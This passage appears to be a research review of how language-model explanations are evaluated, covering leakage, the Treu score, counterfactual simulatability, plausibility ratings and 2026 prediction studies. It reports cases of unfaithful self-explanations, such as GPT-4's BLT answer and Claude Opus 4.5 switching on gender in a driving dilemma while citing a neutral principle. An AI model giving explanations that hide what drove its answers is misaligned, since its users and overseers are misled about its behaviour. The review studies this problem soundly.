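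Crowdworkers also rated explanations from 1 to 5. Whether an explanation leaked the answer was the strongest predictor of its rating, but the differences were small. Leaking explanations averaged 2.58 on the commonsense questions and 3.21 on the sentence pairs, compared with 2.44 and 3.02 for the others. Ratings did not correlate well with leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS). Revealing the answer may therefore raise both an explanation's rating and its usefulness to a classifier, so even if a study found that the two agreed, the agreement might only reflect leakage.

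*RORA* (2024) trains its evaluating model to ignore words that leak the label, and reports that its measure agrees with human evaluation better than other measures do. It controls for leakage differently from LAS, which may explain why their results differ. Explanations can also be useful to a model without leaking the label. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022), explanations that stated background knowledge and were meant not to leak the label still improved a model's predictions.

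### Scoring human-written explanations by their usefulness

Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, applied the same idea to explanations that people had written. They wanted an objective check on quality, because researchers often treat such explanations as a gold standard. Their Treu score adds two changes in accuracy:

Treu = (A_both − A_none) + (A_test − A_none)

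A_none is a model's accuracy without explanations. A_both is its accuracy with explanations in both training and testing, and A_test is its accuracy with explanations only at test time. The table gives the results for T5-base, a language model of about the same generation as GPT-2. The task in ComVE is to identify which of two sentences goes against common sense. The last column, calculated from Yao and colleagues' figures, is the share of errors that disappeared when the model had explanations in both training and testing.

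| Dataset | A_none | A_test | A_both | Treu | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 0.572 | 0.746 | 0.989 | 0.591 | 97% |
| CoS-E v1.11 | 0.608 | 0.610 | 0.803 | 0.197 | 50% |
| CoS-E v1.0 | 0.695 | 0.645 | 0.878 | 0.133 | 60% |
| e-SNLI | 0.907 | 0.676 | 0.981 | −0.157 | 80% |
| ComVE | 0.880 | 0.527 | 0.949 | −0.284 | 58% |

The datasets ranked in the same order with a second model, BART-base. People had judged CoS-E's explanations to be noisy and worse than ECQA's. ECQA also ranks first on Treu, so ratings and usefulness agree on that comparison. But Yao and colleagues emphasise that CoS-E's explanations still helped a great deal, raising accuracy on v1.0 from 69.5% to 87.8%.

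CoS-E ranks above e-SNLI partly because e-SNLI left less room for improvement. T5 was already right on 90.7% of e-SNLI items, so explanations could add at most 9.3 points. Ranked by share of errors removed, e-SNLI moves up to second place, well ahead of both versions of CoS-E. This order fits the human judgements better. The e-SNLI explanations also lowered accuracy sharply when the model had not trained with them. Yao and colleagues suspect that negation caused the drop, but the unfamiliar format may have contributed.

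Treu does not correct for leakage, and the people who wrote these explanations knew the right answers. A clumsy sentence that names the right answer would get a low rating from people but a high Treu score. Leakage probably also accounts for much of ECQA's near-perfect 98.9%, since its explanations argue for the right answer and against each wrong one. Yao and colleagues themselves caution that a higher score does not necessarily mean people would judge the explanations to be better.

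T5-base reached 57.2% on ECQA without explanations, while the BERT classifier in the earlier study by Kunz and colleagues reached only 46.8% with the joint model's explanations. A stronger classifier might have gained little from either generator.

### Evidence from current language models

In *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, a follow-up on GPT-4, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024) argue that the properties that make an explanation good depend on who needs it and why. For example, someone might explain why 12/4 is 3 by describing four people sharing a pizza. The illustration can help a learner even if it played no part in the calculation, but it would not help a developer looking for a fault.

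For reasoning models, the closest parallel to the 2022 result is Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati's *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025). They trained four small language models to answer questions about overlapping events, using four kinds of text as examples of reasoning: traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, summaries of those traces, post hoc explanations of them, and short, correct program-generated traces. The R1 traces gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models, and the program-generated traces were the least useful overall.

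The ratings showed the opposite pattern. One hundred people, 25 for each kind of text, rated five examples each. The R1 traces scored 3.46 out of 5 on whether raters could follow every step, the post hoc explanations 4.28, the summaries 4.54 and the program's traces 4.84. A summary of a trace adds no information about how R1 reached its answer, but the summaries scored more than a point higher than the R1 traces. (Raters in a 2026 study also found explanations from a different model more helpful than the reasoning trace.) Two of the scales are called "faithfulness", but they cover gaps in the reasoning and its fit with the given facts, which a rater can judge without knowing what the model did.

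Usefulness here means usefulness as training material, not as help for a classifier with the item at hand. Bhambri and colleagues did not separate the effects of length and content, and long traces may both improve a model's training more and tire a reader.

Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, found evidence in the other direction. They removed any stated answers from reasoning traces and gave the traces to five models. On medical calculations, the models gave the same answer 25% of the time without a shared trace and up to 66% of the time with one. Fifteen researchers in computer science or healthcare then rated traces produced in four ways, and the traces that brought models into closer agreement tended to get higher ratings.

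A correlation based on four points is fragile, as Pal and colleagues acknowledge. Models also count as agreeing when they give the same wrong answer. Their average accuracy was between 38% and 40% with each of the four kinds of trace, so the large differences in ratings corresponded to only small differences in accuracy. The raters may have been responding to how clearly a trace leads to its conclusion. Such clarity would also make models agree, whether or not the conclusion was right.

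Usefulness to a model is also a poor predictor of usefulness to people. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) showed people short texts with hints about what to look for, and asked whether a person or an AI had written each text. People were right 51.3% of the time, while a language model playing the part of a participant, with the same hints, was right 76.4% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model could already recognise AI-written text, in which case its accuracy is weak evidence that the hints helped it.

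They then trained Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, to write better hints and tested them in a randomised experiment with 1,277 people. People's accuracy was 50.2% without hints and 63.8% with hints from a model rewarded for writing ones expected to lead people to the right decision. Accuracy was at most 55.2% when the model was instead trained on 18,891 human preferences between explanations, or on whether it answered correctly itself. So preferred explanations were not much more useful to people either. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) reports a similar gap between quality and usefulness across five tasks, but language models did the judging, so it is not direct evidence about human ratings.

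The successful hints may have worked partly through a subtle form of leakage. They never stated a verdict, but for AI-written texts 81.4% of them pointed to features that readers associate with AI, compared with less than 40% for every other method. A hint about "neatly balanced emotional contrasts" can reveal the model's prediction to a reader without showing what led to it.

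## Whether better-rated explanations help people predict a model's answers

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) found that people's ratings of an explanation were almost no guide to how well it let people predict the model's answers. The study used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long out of date. Its test suits people who want to understand the model that wrote an explanation, because they need to anticipate what that model will do next. Giving explanations to a classifier instead tests whether they help it find the right label.

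### The BLT in Casablanca

The paper opens with an example in which GPT-4 answered yes to the question "Is it hard to get a BLT in Casablanca?" It explained that Casablanca is in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork for religious reasons, and that a BLT contains bacon, which is pork. The explanation is sensible and factually correct, so a rater would have little reason to mark it down.

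A reader of the explanation would expect GPT-4 to also answer yes to "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?", but it answered no. Either the point about pork did not produce the first answer, or GPT-4 did not apply it consistently. In both cases, the explanation misleads the reader about how the model behaves.

The contradiction is a problem whichever answer is right. The dataset's answer to the BLT question is yes, but Chen and colleagues note that this may not be true of the real Casablanca. Their test compares the model with itself, so it avoids Jacovi and Goldberg's complaint about tests that rely on a dataset's correct labels.

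### From an explanation to a score

The procedure for yes-or-no questions has four steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read the question, answer and explanation, and write follow-up questions whose answers a reader should be able to guess. These are the counterfactuals, ten for each explanation.
3. Three crowdworkers read the same material and decide whether it implies an answer to each follow-up, and if so, which. The researchers discard follow-ups for which it implies none.
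4. The model answers the remaining follow-ups, and the researchers count how often its answers match the ones people expected.

In step 3, the crowdworkers had to predict the model's answer rather than give the correct one. If an explanation says that all birds can fly, they should expect the model to say penguins can fly. If the explanation leaves out a fact they need, they should look it up and assume the model knows it. For example, one explanation gave the height of Olympus Mons but not the depth of the Japan Trench.

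Under this rule, a gap in the model's knowledge can lower precision. Suppose a model's explanation is that omnivores can use chopsticks, but the model wrongly classifies pigs as non-omnivores. It could then answer that pigs can't use chopsticks without contradicting its explanation, and the test would still count a mismatch. Chen and colleagues accepted this because checking the model's knowledge for every follow-up question would take too long.

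The main score is precision, the share of usable follow-ups on which people's expectation matched the model's answer:

precision = (1 / |C\*|) Σ 1[h(x′) = o(x′)]

C\* is the set of follow-ups for which people could infer an answer, and |C\*| is the number of follow-ups in it. For a follow-up x′, h(x′) is the answer people expected and o(x′) is the model's actual answer. The bracket equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

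The other score, generality, measures how varied the usable follow-ups are:

generality = 1 − average of α(x′, x″) over all pairs in C\*

α is the similarity of two follow-ups. One version divides the number of words they share by the number of different words in the two together, ignoring words such as "is" and "the". An explanation based on the claim that humans do not eat meat has more varied follow-ups than one based on the claim that Muslims do not eat pork, so it is more general.

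The table applies both formulas to the BLT explanation. Only the first follow-up and GPT-4's answer to it come from the paper's account of the model's behaviour. The other model answers are invented.

| Follow-up | Answer people expect | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca? | Yes | No |
| Is it difficult to find a ham sandwich in Casablanca? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it hard to buy bacon in Rabat? | Yes | Yes |
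| Is it easy to find a café in Casablanca? | Cannot tell | Not used |

Precision is 2/3, or 67%. For generality, the first two questions share "find" and "Casablanca" out of eight different words, a similarity of 0.25. The first and third share only "hard" out of eight, a similarity of 0.125, and the second and third share no words. The average similarity is 0.125, so generality is 1 − 0.125, or 0.875. If the second question had used "hard" instead of "difficult", generality would have been 0.77, so synonyms can raise the score on this version of the measure. The researchers also tried two other measures of similarity, including one that compares numerical representations of whole sentences.

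An explanation's generality (how many different questions it leads people to predict the model's answers to) was almost uncorrelated with its precision (how often those predictions are right).

### How precise the explanations were

Chen and colleagues used two tasks. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, like the one about the BLT. In the Stanford Human Preference task (SHP), the model reads an online post and two replies and chooses the more helpful one. Each model gave its explanation either before or after its answer.

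| Precision | StrategyQA | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, explained first | 77.3% | 86.3% |
| GPT-3.5, answered first | 76.8% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4, explained first | 81.1% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4, answered first | 83.9% | 91.5% |

The researchers had expected explaining first to give more precise explanations, because the answer then depends on a text that includes the explanation. It made little difference. Averaged over the two models, post hoc explanations were 1.2 points more precise on StrategyQA and 1.3 points less precise on SHP. (The paper's text has both differences the wrong way round, going by its own table.)

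Average precision on StrategyQA was about 80%, compared with the 50% that guessing would give. The researchers did not measure how well people could predict the answers without an explanation, but the models answered 75.9% of the original StrategyQA questions correctly. If the follow-up questions were similarly difficult, a person who ignored the explanation and gave the correct answer would have matched the model about 76% of the time. The explanations may therefore have helped very little.

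SHP has the same problem. In one sample follow-up from the researchers' prompts, someone asks for help with stress and weight gain. One reply begins "Just hit the gym and start working out!", and the other is long, sympathetic and detailed. Most people could guess which reply a language model would choose without reading an explanation of an earlier choice.

Hase and Bansal had dealt with both difficulties in 2020 by testing people before and after they saw explanations, and by balancing right and wrong predictions. In their counterfactual test, people predicted 63% of the model's outputs before seeing any explanations. Only one of five kinds of explanation clearly improved on this, by 9.5 points. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) again includes a phase without explanations, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports no benefit from explanations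 given by models without special training.

Chen and colleagues checked that precision can detect bad explanations. They took StrategyQA questions that a model had answered correctly and made it generate explanations for the wrong answer. Precision was 38.2%, compared with 83.4% for the model's normal explanations on the same questions. The lower figure is worse than chance because an argument for a wrong answer leads people to expect more wrong answers, and the model mostly gives right ones.

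This partly answers the worry about the missing baseline, since the explanations evidently changed what people expected. But the test is easy. An explanation that defends a wrong answer usually contains a false statement or a bad inference, so ordinary raters would probably have rejected most of these explanations too. Ratings and precision are much more likely to diverge when a model defends the answer it actually chose.

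Chen and colleagues added a comparison with people in the published 2024 version of their paper. Annotators explained their own answers to StrategyQA questions and then answered follow-ups. Their explanations had a precision of 91.5%, compared with 82.8% for GPT-4 on the same questions, so GPT-4's explanations misled about twice as often. Memory may explain some of the gap, because people could recall what they had written and try to stay consistent with it, while GPT-4 received each follow-up as a new question.

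Annotators often disagreed about what to expect from the model, with an average Kappa of 0.504 on StrategyQA and 0.265 on SHP. For example, one explanation compared the lifespans of monkeys and humans, and the follow-up question was "Can turtles outlive sharks?" Some annotators thought the explanation implied an answer, since it showed that the model compares lifespans. Others thought it implied nothing, since it did not mention turtles or sharks.

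GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, with a Kappa of 0.486 on StrategyQA and 0.296 on SHP. The researchers therefore used GPT-4 instead of people to make the predictions for SHP. This is a weak justification, because it is easy to match people who barely agree. The StrategyQA results are better evidence of what explanations convey to human readers, because people made all the predictions.

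### Plausibility against precision

To measure plausibility, Chen and colleagues showed crowdworkers a StrategyQA question, its correct answer and several explanations, and asked whether each explanation justified the answer (yes, moderate or no). A good explanation had to be factually correct, easy to understand and complete, and do more than restate the answer. The instructions also advised crowdworkers to think of their own explanation before reading the model's, then judge the model's against their own. A high score therefore means roughly that the model explained the answer as a well-informed person would.

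Each question had four explanations, one from each model in each order. The researchers calculated the correlation between plausibility and precision across each question's four explanations, then averaged the correlations over all questions. The average was 0.012, or 0.021 when they used ranks instead of scores. People's ratings were therefore almost useless for telling which of two explanations for the same question would better help people predict the model's answers.

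The BLT explanation shows that an explanation can be plausible but imprecise, and the reverse is also possible. One of the researchers' sample explanations says that Asian black bears can use chopsticks because they are omnivores and omnivores can use chopsticks. Raters should mark this down because it is false, but it leads a reader to expect the model to say that pigs can use chopsticks too. If the model does make that mistake, the reader has predicted its answer correctly.

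The wording of the rating task may have contributed to the low correlation, because raters checked explanations against the correct answer and so would mark down an accurate account of a model's mistake. Hase and Bansal asked raters about the model instead, which is fairer, but those ratings did not predict how much explanations helped people in the counterfactual test either. Students gave some of the highest ratings to a combination of four methods that did not clearly improve their predictions. The study had only 32 participants and did not use explanations written in sentences, but its result suggests that changing the question would not be enough to make ratings predict how much explanations help.

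### How much noise could hide

Raters often disagreed about plausibility, and their scores correlated with one another at only 0.388. As with the informativeness scores for G-Defense, this limits how strongly the ratings can correlate with anything else. When both measures are noisy, the relationship is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures. If the researchers used single ratings, the reliability of plausibility was about 0.388. Suppose that precision had no noise at all and that the true correlation was perfect. The observed correlation would then be √0.388, or about 0.62. If they averaged three ratings for each explanation, the limit would be about 0.81.

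The observed correlation of 0.012 is far below either limit. Noise in the ratings could reduce a true correlation of 1 to 0.62, or one of 0.5 to 0.31, but noise alone could not reduce either to 0.012. Correcting for the noise in single ratings gives an estimated true correlation of only 0.02.

Measured precision is also noisy. About 59% of the StrategyQA follow-ups were usable, so each explanation's score typically rested on about six answers. If an explanation's true precision is 80%, its score will typically be off by about 16 percentage points, which may well be more than the real differences between explanations. If true precision varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, only about 29% of the variance in measured precision comes from real differences between explanations, and the limit on the observed correlation falls from 0.62 to about 0.33.

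The 2023 version of the paper says that neither noise in plausibility nor noise in precision can explain the weak correlation. The 2024 version says this only about noise in plausibility. The narrower claim is the right one because the 0.388 figure measures agreement about plausibility, not the reliability of precision.

Allowing for noise in precision leaves the best estimate close to zero, at about 0.04, but makes the uncertainty matter more. When two measures are unrelated, their correlation across only four explanations has a standard deviation of 0.58, so values of 0.5 or −0.5 are common. Averaging over many questions gives a more stable figure, but Chen and colleagues report no margin of error for the average. With 100 questions, the 95% range for the average would be roughly −0.10 to 0.13. If noise in both measures reduced the observed correlation to a third of the true one, a true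 correlation of up to about 0.4 would still be possible.

The data therefore make a strong relationship between plausibility and precision unlikely but do not rule out a modest one. If precision is as noisy as in this example, collecting more follow-ups for each explanation would settle the question better than recruiting more raters.

Having only four explanations per question limits the comparison in other ways. If all four receive the same rating, the correlation for that question is undefined, and this must happen fairly often on a three-option scale. The four explanations also come from two different models, so a difference in precision may reflect how consistently each model answers rather than how good its explanations are.

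Comparing explanations of the same question prevents a correlation that arises only because difficult questions lower both scores. However, it also means that the study cannot show whether low ratings help identify questions on which all of a model's explanations are misleading.

Chen and colleagues conclude that training models on human approval may not make their explanations more useful for predicting the models' answers. They did not test this by training a model, but Shu and colleagues later ran an experiment in which training on people's preferences barely improved the usefulness of hints, which fits the conclusion.

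An explanation can also be precise without being faithful. For example, the classifier that relies on the word "waiter" cites the long wait instead. If most of the follow-ups are about slow waiters, people will predict its labels correctly and the explanation will seem precise. Only a follow-up such as the one about the charming waiter would show that the explanation is unfaithful. Language models write the follow-ups from the explanation, so the follow-ups may rarely test causes it doesn't mention. Low precision is therefore better evidence that an explanation is flawed than high precision is that it is faithful.

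### Summaries and medical advice

Nobody can predict the exact words of a paragraph a model writes, so Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, adapted the test by asking which points the text should contain. GPT-4 Turbo split each explanation into points and wrote new inputs to which those points should apply. Precision was the share of the expected points that appeared in the model's new output.

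For example, a model explained its advice to a patient who had had a runny nose and frequent sneezing for over three months. The explanation recommended an endoscopy or imaging, a test for bacterial infection, and rinsing the nose with saline. For another patient with the same symptoms, the model suggested saline and an antihistamine, but no endoscopy, imaging or bacterial test. One of the three expected recommendations appeared, so the explanation's precision was 1/3.

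Student annotators checked 26 of GPT-4 Turbo's explanations of news summaries and 30 of its explanations of medical advice, with up to three new inputs for each explanation:

| | News summaries | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, explained first | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Precision, answered first | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Generality, explained first | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Generality, answered first | 0.49 | 0.26 |
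| New inputs to which the explanation applied | 74 of 76 | 52 of 90 |
| Explanations that GPT-4 Turbo split correctly | 96% | 57% |
| Average Kappa between annotators | 0.54 | 0.74 |

The differences in precision and generality were statistically significant between the two tasks, but not between explaining first and answering first. An automatic evaluation of three other models, with GPT-4 Turbo as the annotator, found a similar gap between the tasks. Precision ranged from 0.66 to 0.93 for summaries and from 0.46 to 0.66 for medical advice.

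Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models may explain skills, such as summarising, better than they explain decisions that depend on stored knowledge. But they also prompted the models for different kinds of explanation in the two tasks. For summaries, they encouraged general statements that avoided the article's topic, such as "a summary should focus on the key event". Almost any competent summary mentions the key event, so a reader could expect this without an explanation, and the statement would be equally precise if a different model had written the summary. Like the earlier study, theirs did not test what people could predict without explanations.

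The low scores for medical advice are also hard to interpret. When the researchers gave the model its original explanation and had it write the new advice to match, precision rose to 1.00. They take this as evidence that the low scores reflect the model's behaviour rather than faults in the scoring. But a model's advice may change for good reason. In one of their examples, a person has chest pain during exercise, and a model might suggest warming up or exercising less hard. If the person adds that they recently started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model might advise them to stop taking it. Someone who relied on the first explanation would have failed to predict the new advice, but that does not show that the explanation was false.

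The study did not collect plausibility ratings, and Limpijankit and colleagues leave the comparison between plausibility and precision to future work. Medical advice would be a demanding test, because raters may find an explanation that cites a patient's own symptoms more plausible than a general rule about summaries, even though it predicted what the model wrote next less reliably.

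## Prediction tests of 2026, with people and with models as predictors

Two studies from early 2026 measured how often a predictor is right without the explanation, a baseline that Chen and colleagues' test lacked. Their results seem to conflict. Explanations removed up to about a third of the errors when other language models made the predictions, but hardly improved people's predictions while greatly increasing their confidence.

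### Models as predictors

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, from February 2026, tested 18 models that were current at the start of the year, from the Claude 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. Each model answered questions with two possible answers and explained its choices. Six of the seven datasets were tables of records that the researchers turned into short descriptions, for example of a patient who might have heart disease or an employee who might leave. The seventh contained moral dilemmas about self-driving cars.

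Five other models acted as predictors. Each received a description, the first model's answer to it and a second, similar description, and predicted how the first model would answer the second one. It then predicted again with the explanation added. In the six tabular datasets, the second description was another record from the same table that differed in at most two features, such as age or cholesterol. There were 7,000 pairs in all.

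The main measure is normalised simulatability gain (NSG), the share of the predictors' errors that the explanations remove:

NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

A_with and A_without are the shares of correct predictions with and without the explanation. For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.5% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them. The gain was 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, so NSG was 34.7%. The table gives results for the smallest and largest models in each family. The last column gives the share of cases in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

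| Model | Right without explanation | Right with explanation | NSG | All predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
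| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Explanations helped for all 18 models, but larger models did not always explain themselves better. In the Qwen 3 family, NSG rose with each increase in model size. In the Gemma 3 family, it peaked at 36.5% for the 4B model, the highest score in the study. Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 33.8%, scored higher than both the smaller Haiku and the larger Opus. Very small models seem to explain themselves badly, but beyond a modest size, greater ability brought no clear improvement. Giving models more time to reason made little difference.

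### Whether the explanation has to come from the model itself

A sensible explanation might help a predictor regardless of which model wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. NSG fell in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The researchers concluded that models have some privileged knowledge of their own decisions.

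One of their examples shows what such knowledge could be. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman with a low salary and an entry-level job would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2 put most weight on her short time there, and Sonnet on her low pay and junior position for someone of her age and education. In the second description, she had a postgraduate degree and had been at the company for three to five years. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's answer when they had that model's own explanation, and got it wrong when they had the other model's. Both explanations are sensible, so rating them for plausibility would not have shown which belonged to which model.

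On average, though, the advantage was small. Explanations from other families had an NSG of 28.0% to 33.2%, compared with 30.2% to 35.9% for the models' own. About nine tenths of the benefit therefore did not depend on which family the explanation came from. A model's own explanation raised prediction accuracy by only about half a point to one point more than one from another family.

This result is awkward for the study, which defines a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict the model's behaviour. By that definition, an explanation from a model with no access to the decision process would be about 90% as faithful as the real one. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes simulatability more cautiously, as a measure of how useful an explanation is rather than how faithful it is to what happens inside the model.

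The shared benefit may come partly from reasons that many models have in common. It may also come from correcting the predictors' bias towards predicting a change of answer. In cases where the model kept its answer, they wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without explanations and 12% to 20% of the time with them. Any good defence of the first answer might make a predictor less likely to predict a change. The two strongest predictors had less of this bias, and explanations improved their predictions by only about 5 points, compared with 11 to 12 points for the other three.

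Comparing a model's own explanation with another model's therefore provides the study's best evidence that self-explanations carry information about the particular model that wrote them. The effect is modest but consistent across model families, and general good sense cannot account for it.

### An explanation that misled every predictor

In one moral dilemma, a self-driving car with failed brakes could continue into a barrier, killing the four men in the car, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to continue. It explained that both sides had the same number of people and the same professions, so the deciding factor was the principle of not actively causing direct harm.

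The researchers then swapped the genders. The principle still favoured continuing, but Claude Opus 4.5 chose to swerve, which killed the four men. GPT-5.2 gave a similar explanation and made the same switch. Raters would probably score the explanation well because it is articulate and appeals to a well-known principle, but it gives them no reason to suspect that gender mattered.

A single switch could be due to chance, since each model answered each question only once. To measure the effect of randomness, the researchers had two models answer repeatedly. A predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual scores were 35.6% and 34.9%, so most of the remaining errors have a cause other than randomness.

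The researchers call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. The rate of highly misleading explanations, 5.8% to 15.1%, overstates how often explanations cause the errors, because the predictors would have got some of these cases wrong anyway.

Explanations can also mislead by leaving something out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman in an executive job earned more than $50,000, and cited her occupation as the main reason. When the description changed to a Black, divorced woman with the same job, it predicted that she earned less. The explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. But the researchers found no general pattern of explanations leaving out the influence of race. In the income dataset, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age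 did.

Average NSG also varied widely by subject, from 42.8% for diabetes to 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, so the overall average of about a third is a poor guide to any one kind of decision. On the dilemmas, explanations from all four Gemma 3 models made the predictors worse, with an NSG of −30.4% for the 12B model.

### People as predictors

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026) had 28 volunteers predict the answers of GPT-4, a model much older than the paper. The volunteers were students, from bachelor's to doctoral level, and most used language models often. The test used 50 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, each with seven follow-up questions.

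In the first phase, participants saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. In the second, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its answer, which it had written either before or after answering. In both phases, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that they could predict GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, guessed whether it would be yes or no, and wrote down their reasons. The instructions stressed that they should predict GPT-4's answer even if they thought it would be wrong.

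Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, while the share of correct predictions rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. The table shows the results for each kind of follow-up. Language models wrote the first three kinds freely, and the researchers designed the other four to change a question in a particular way.

| Follow-up | Right without explanation | Right with explanation | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
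| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | +1 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Reverses an assumption | 36% | 40% | +4 |
| Adds background facts | 76% | 82% | +6 |
| Replaces a key term | 76% | 80% | +4 |
| Changes a word such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% | +2 |

The kind of follow-up affected people's accuracy far more than the explanation did. For example, GPT-4 answered no when asked whether you could replace the pins in a bowling alley with Dustin Hoffman's Oscars. The follow-up that reversed an assumption was whether you could do so if the Oscars had the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. People wrongly predicted the answers to most follow-ups of this kind, even with an explanation. They did best on the last three kinds, where the models' answers changed about 35% to 40% of the time, compared with about half the time for the other kinds.

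The samples are too small to establish the paper's conclusion that explanations help people make more accurate predictions. With 100 predictions of each kind, a change of 6 percentage points could easily be chance. Over 700 predictions, an increase of 2 points is about 14 more correct answers, and its 95% confidence interval would be roughly −3 to +7 points if the predictions were independent.

The explanations always came in the second phase, with questions that participants had already seen, and no group answered twice without explanations. Familiarity with the questions could therefore have raised confidence, and it could also account for the small improvement in predictions.

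The participants' written reasons show how an explanation can help or hurt. People often predicted well when the explanation stated a rule they could apply directly to the follow-up. But some abandoned a correct guess because of a persuasive detail. One participant wrote that an explanation compared mail carriers to people in more dangerous jobs, "so police officers will be judged dangerous", but that guess was wrong.

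### Why the two results differ

On the February study's NSG scale, the participants' improvement is about 5%, compared with 11% to 36.5% when models made the predictions. Models may extract more from an explanation than people do. The January study allows a more direct comparison because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 also acted as predictors. On average, explanations raised GPT-3.5's score by about 31 points and GPT-4.1's by about 15, compared with 2 for people.

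Much of this difference comes from the scoring. The models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people had to choose yes or no. On follow-ups written by GPT-4, GPT-4's step-by-step explanations raised GPT-4.1's score from 66.0% to 80.9%. But GPT-4.1 guessed in 76.8% of cases without explanations and 91.9% with them, and the share of its guesses that were right rose only from 86.0% to 88.1%. If it had picked yes or no at random instead of declining, its score would have risen from about 78% to 85%, a gain of 7 points instead of 15. The explanations mainly made GPT-4.1 guess more often, much as they made people more confident.

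The models' gain of 7 points is still larger than people's, so models may be better at using explanations. But they are certainly a poor substitute for people here, because the models and the participants gave the same yes-or-no prediction only about 60% of the time, and unrelated guesses would match about half the time. The full title of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* also warns that models acting as predictors can bypass the explanation.

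The tasks probably explain more of the difference. In the February study, the models had to discuss how the facts in a description influenced their decision and list the most important ones. The predictors saw this list, and the new description differed in only one or two features. If a model says that an employee's short time at a company matters most and the new description changes that, the prediction is easy. StrategyQA follow-ups, however, often depend on facts the explanation never mentions. The February researchers criticise freely written follow-ups for this reason.

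They also tried their method on written questions about social stereotypes, with the same five predictors. NSG fell to 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, about as low as the 5% for people on StrategyQA. So changing the task can remove most of the gain even when models make the predictions. The subject matter may have contributed too, since NSG was also low for the moral dilemmas.

In the February study, NSG also fell as the researchers allowed the counterfactuals to differ from the original in more features. This is to be expected, because an explanation of one decision gives less information about a very different case. An NSG of a third therefore applies to small changes to a familiar kind of record, and would probably be lower for the more varied questions that people ask.

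Sample size explains less of the difference between the studies. The human study is too small to show whether explanations helped at all, but its likely range of effects excludes 10 points, which many models in the February study achieved. GPT-4's age doesn't obviously explain the difference either, because the small Gemma 3 4B had the highest NSG in the February study.

The kind of explanation also matters, but its effect differs between studies. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), GPT-5 mini predicted how three small models would answer questions about Wikipedia passages. Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer raised the share of exact predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, while post hoc explanations raised it by only 3 to 4. The January study found no clear difference between the two. In the February study, the Qwen models' short explanations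 were more useful than their reasoning traces, which were over five times as long.

The two studies therefore conflict less than their headline numbers suggest. Explanations can carry useful information about a model's behaviour even if people fail to benefit from it on a task where it is hard to apply. Researchers would need to test people on the February study's patient and employee cases to find out how much the results depend on whether the predictor is a person or a model.

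### What confidence implies for informativeness ratings

A rater who scores informativeness reports a feeling of understanding, and ordinary rating studies don't test whether that feeling is justified. The January participants' confidence is a similar kind of report, but the researchers could compare it with prediction accuracy. Confidence rose by more than a full point on a five-point scale, while accuracy barely improved. An explanation could likewise be rated highly informative without helping its reader predict the model's behavior.

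The parallel is imperfect because nobody in the study rated informativeness. People might also have understood a particular answer better without being able to apply that understanding to a new question, but a user who wants to know when to rely on a model needs to be able to do that. The near-zero correlation that Chen and colleagues reported between plausibility ratings and precision supports the same conclusion.

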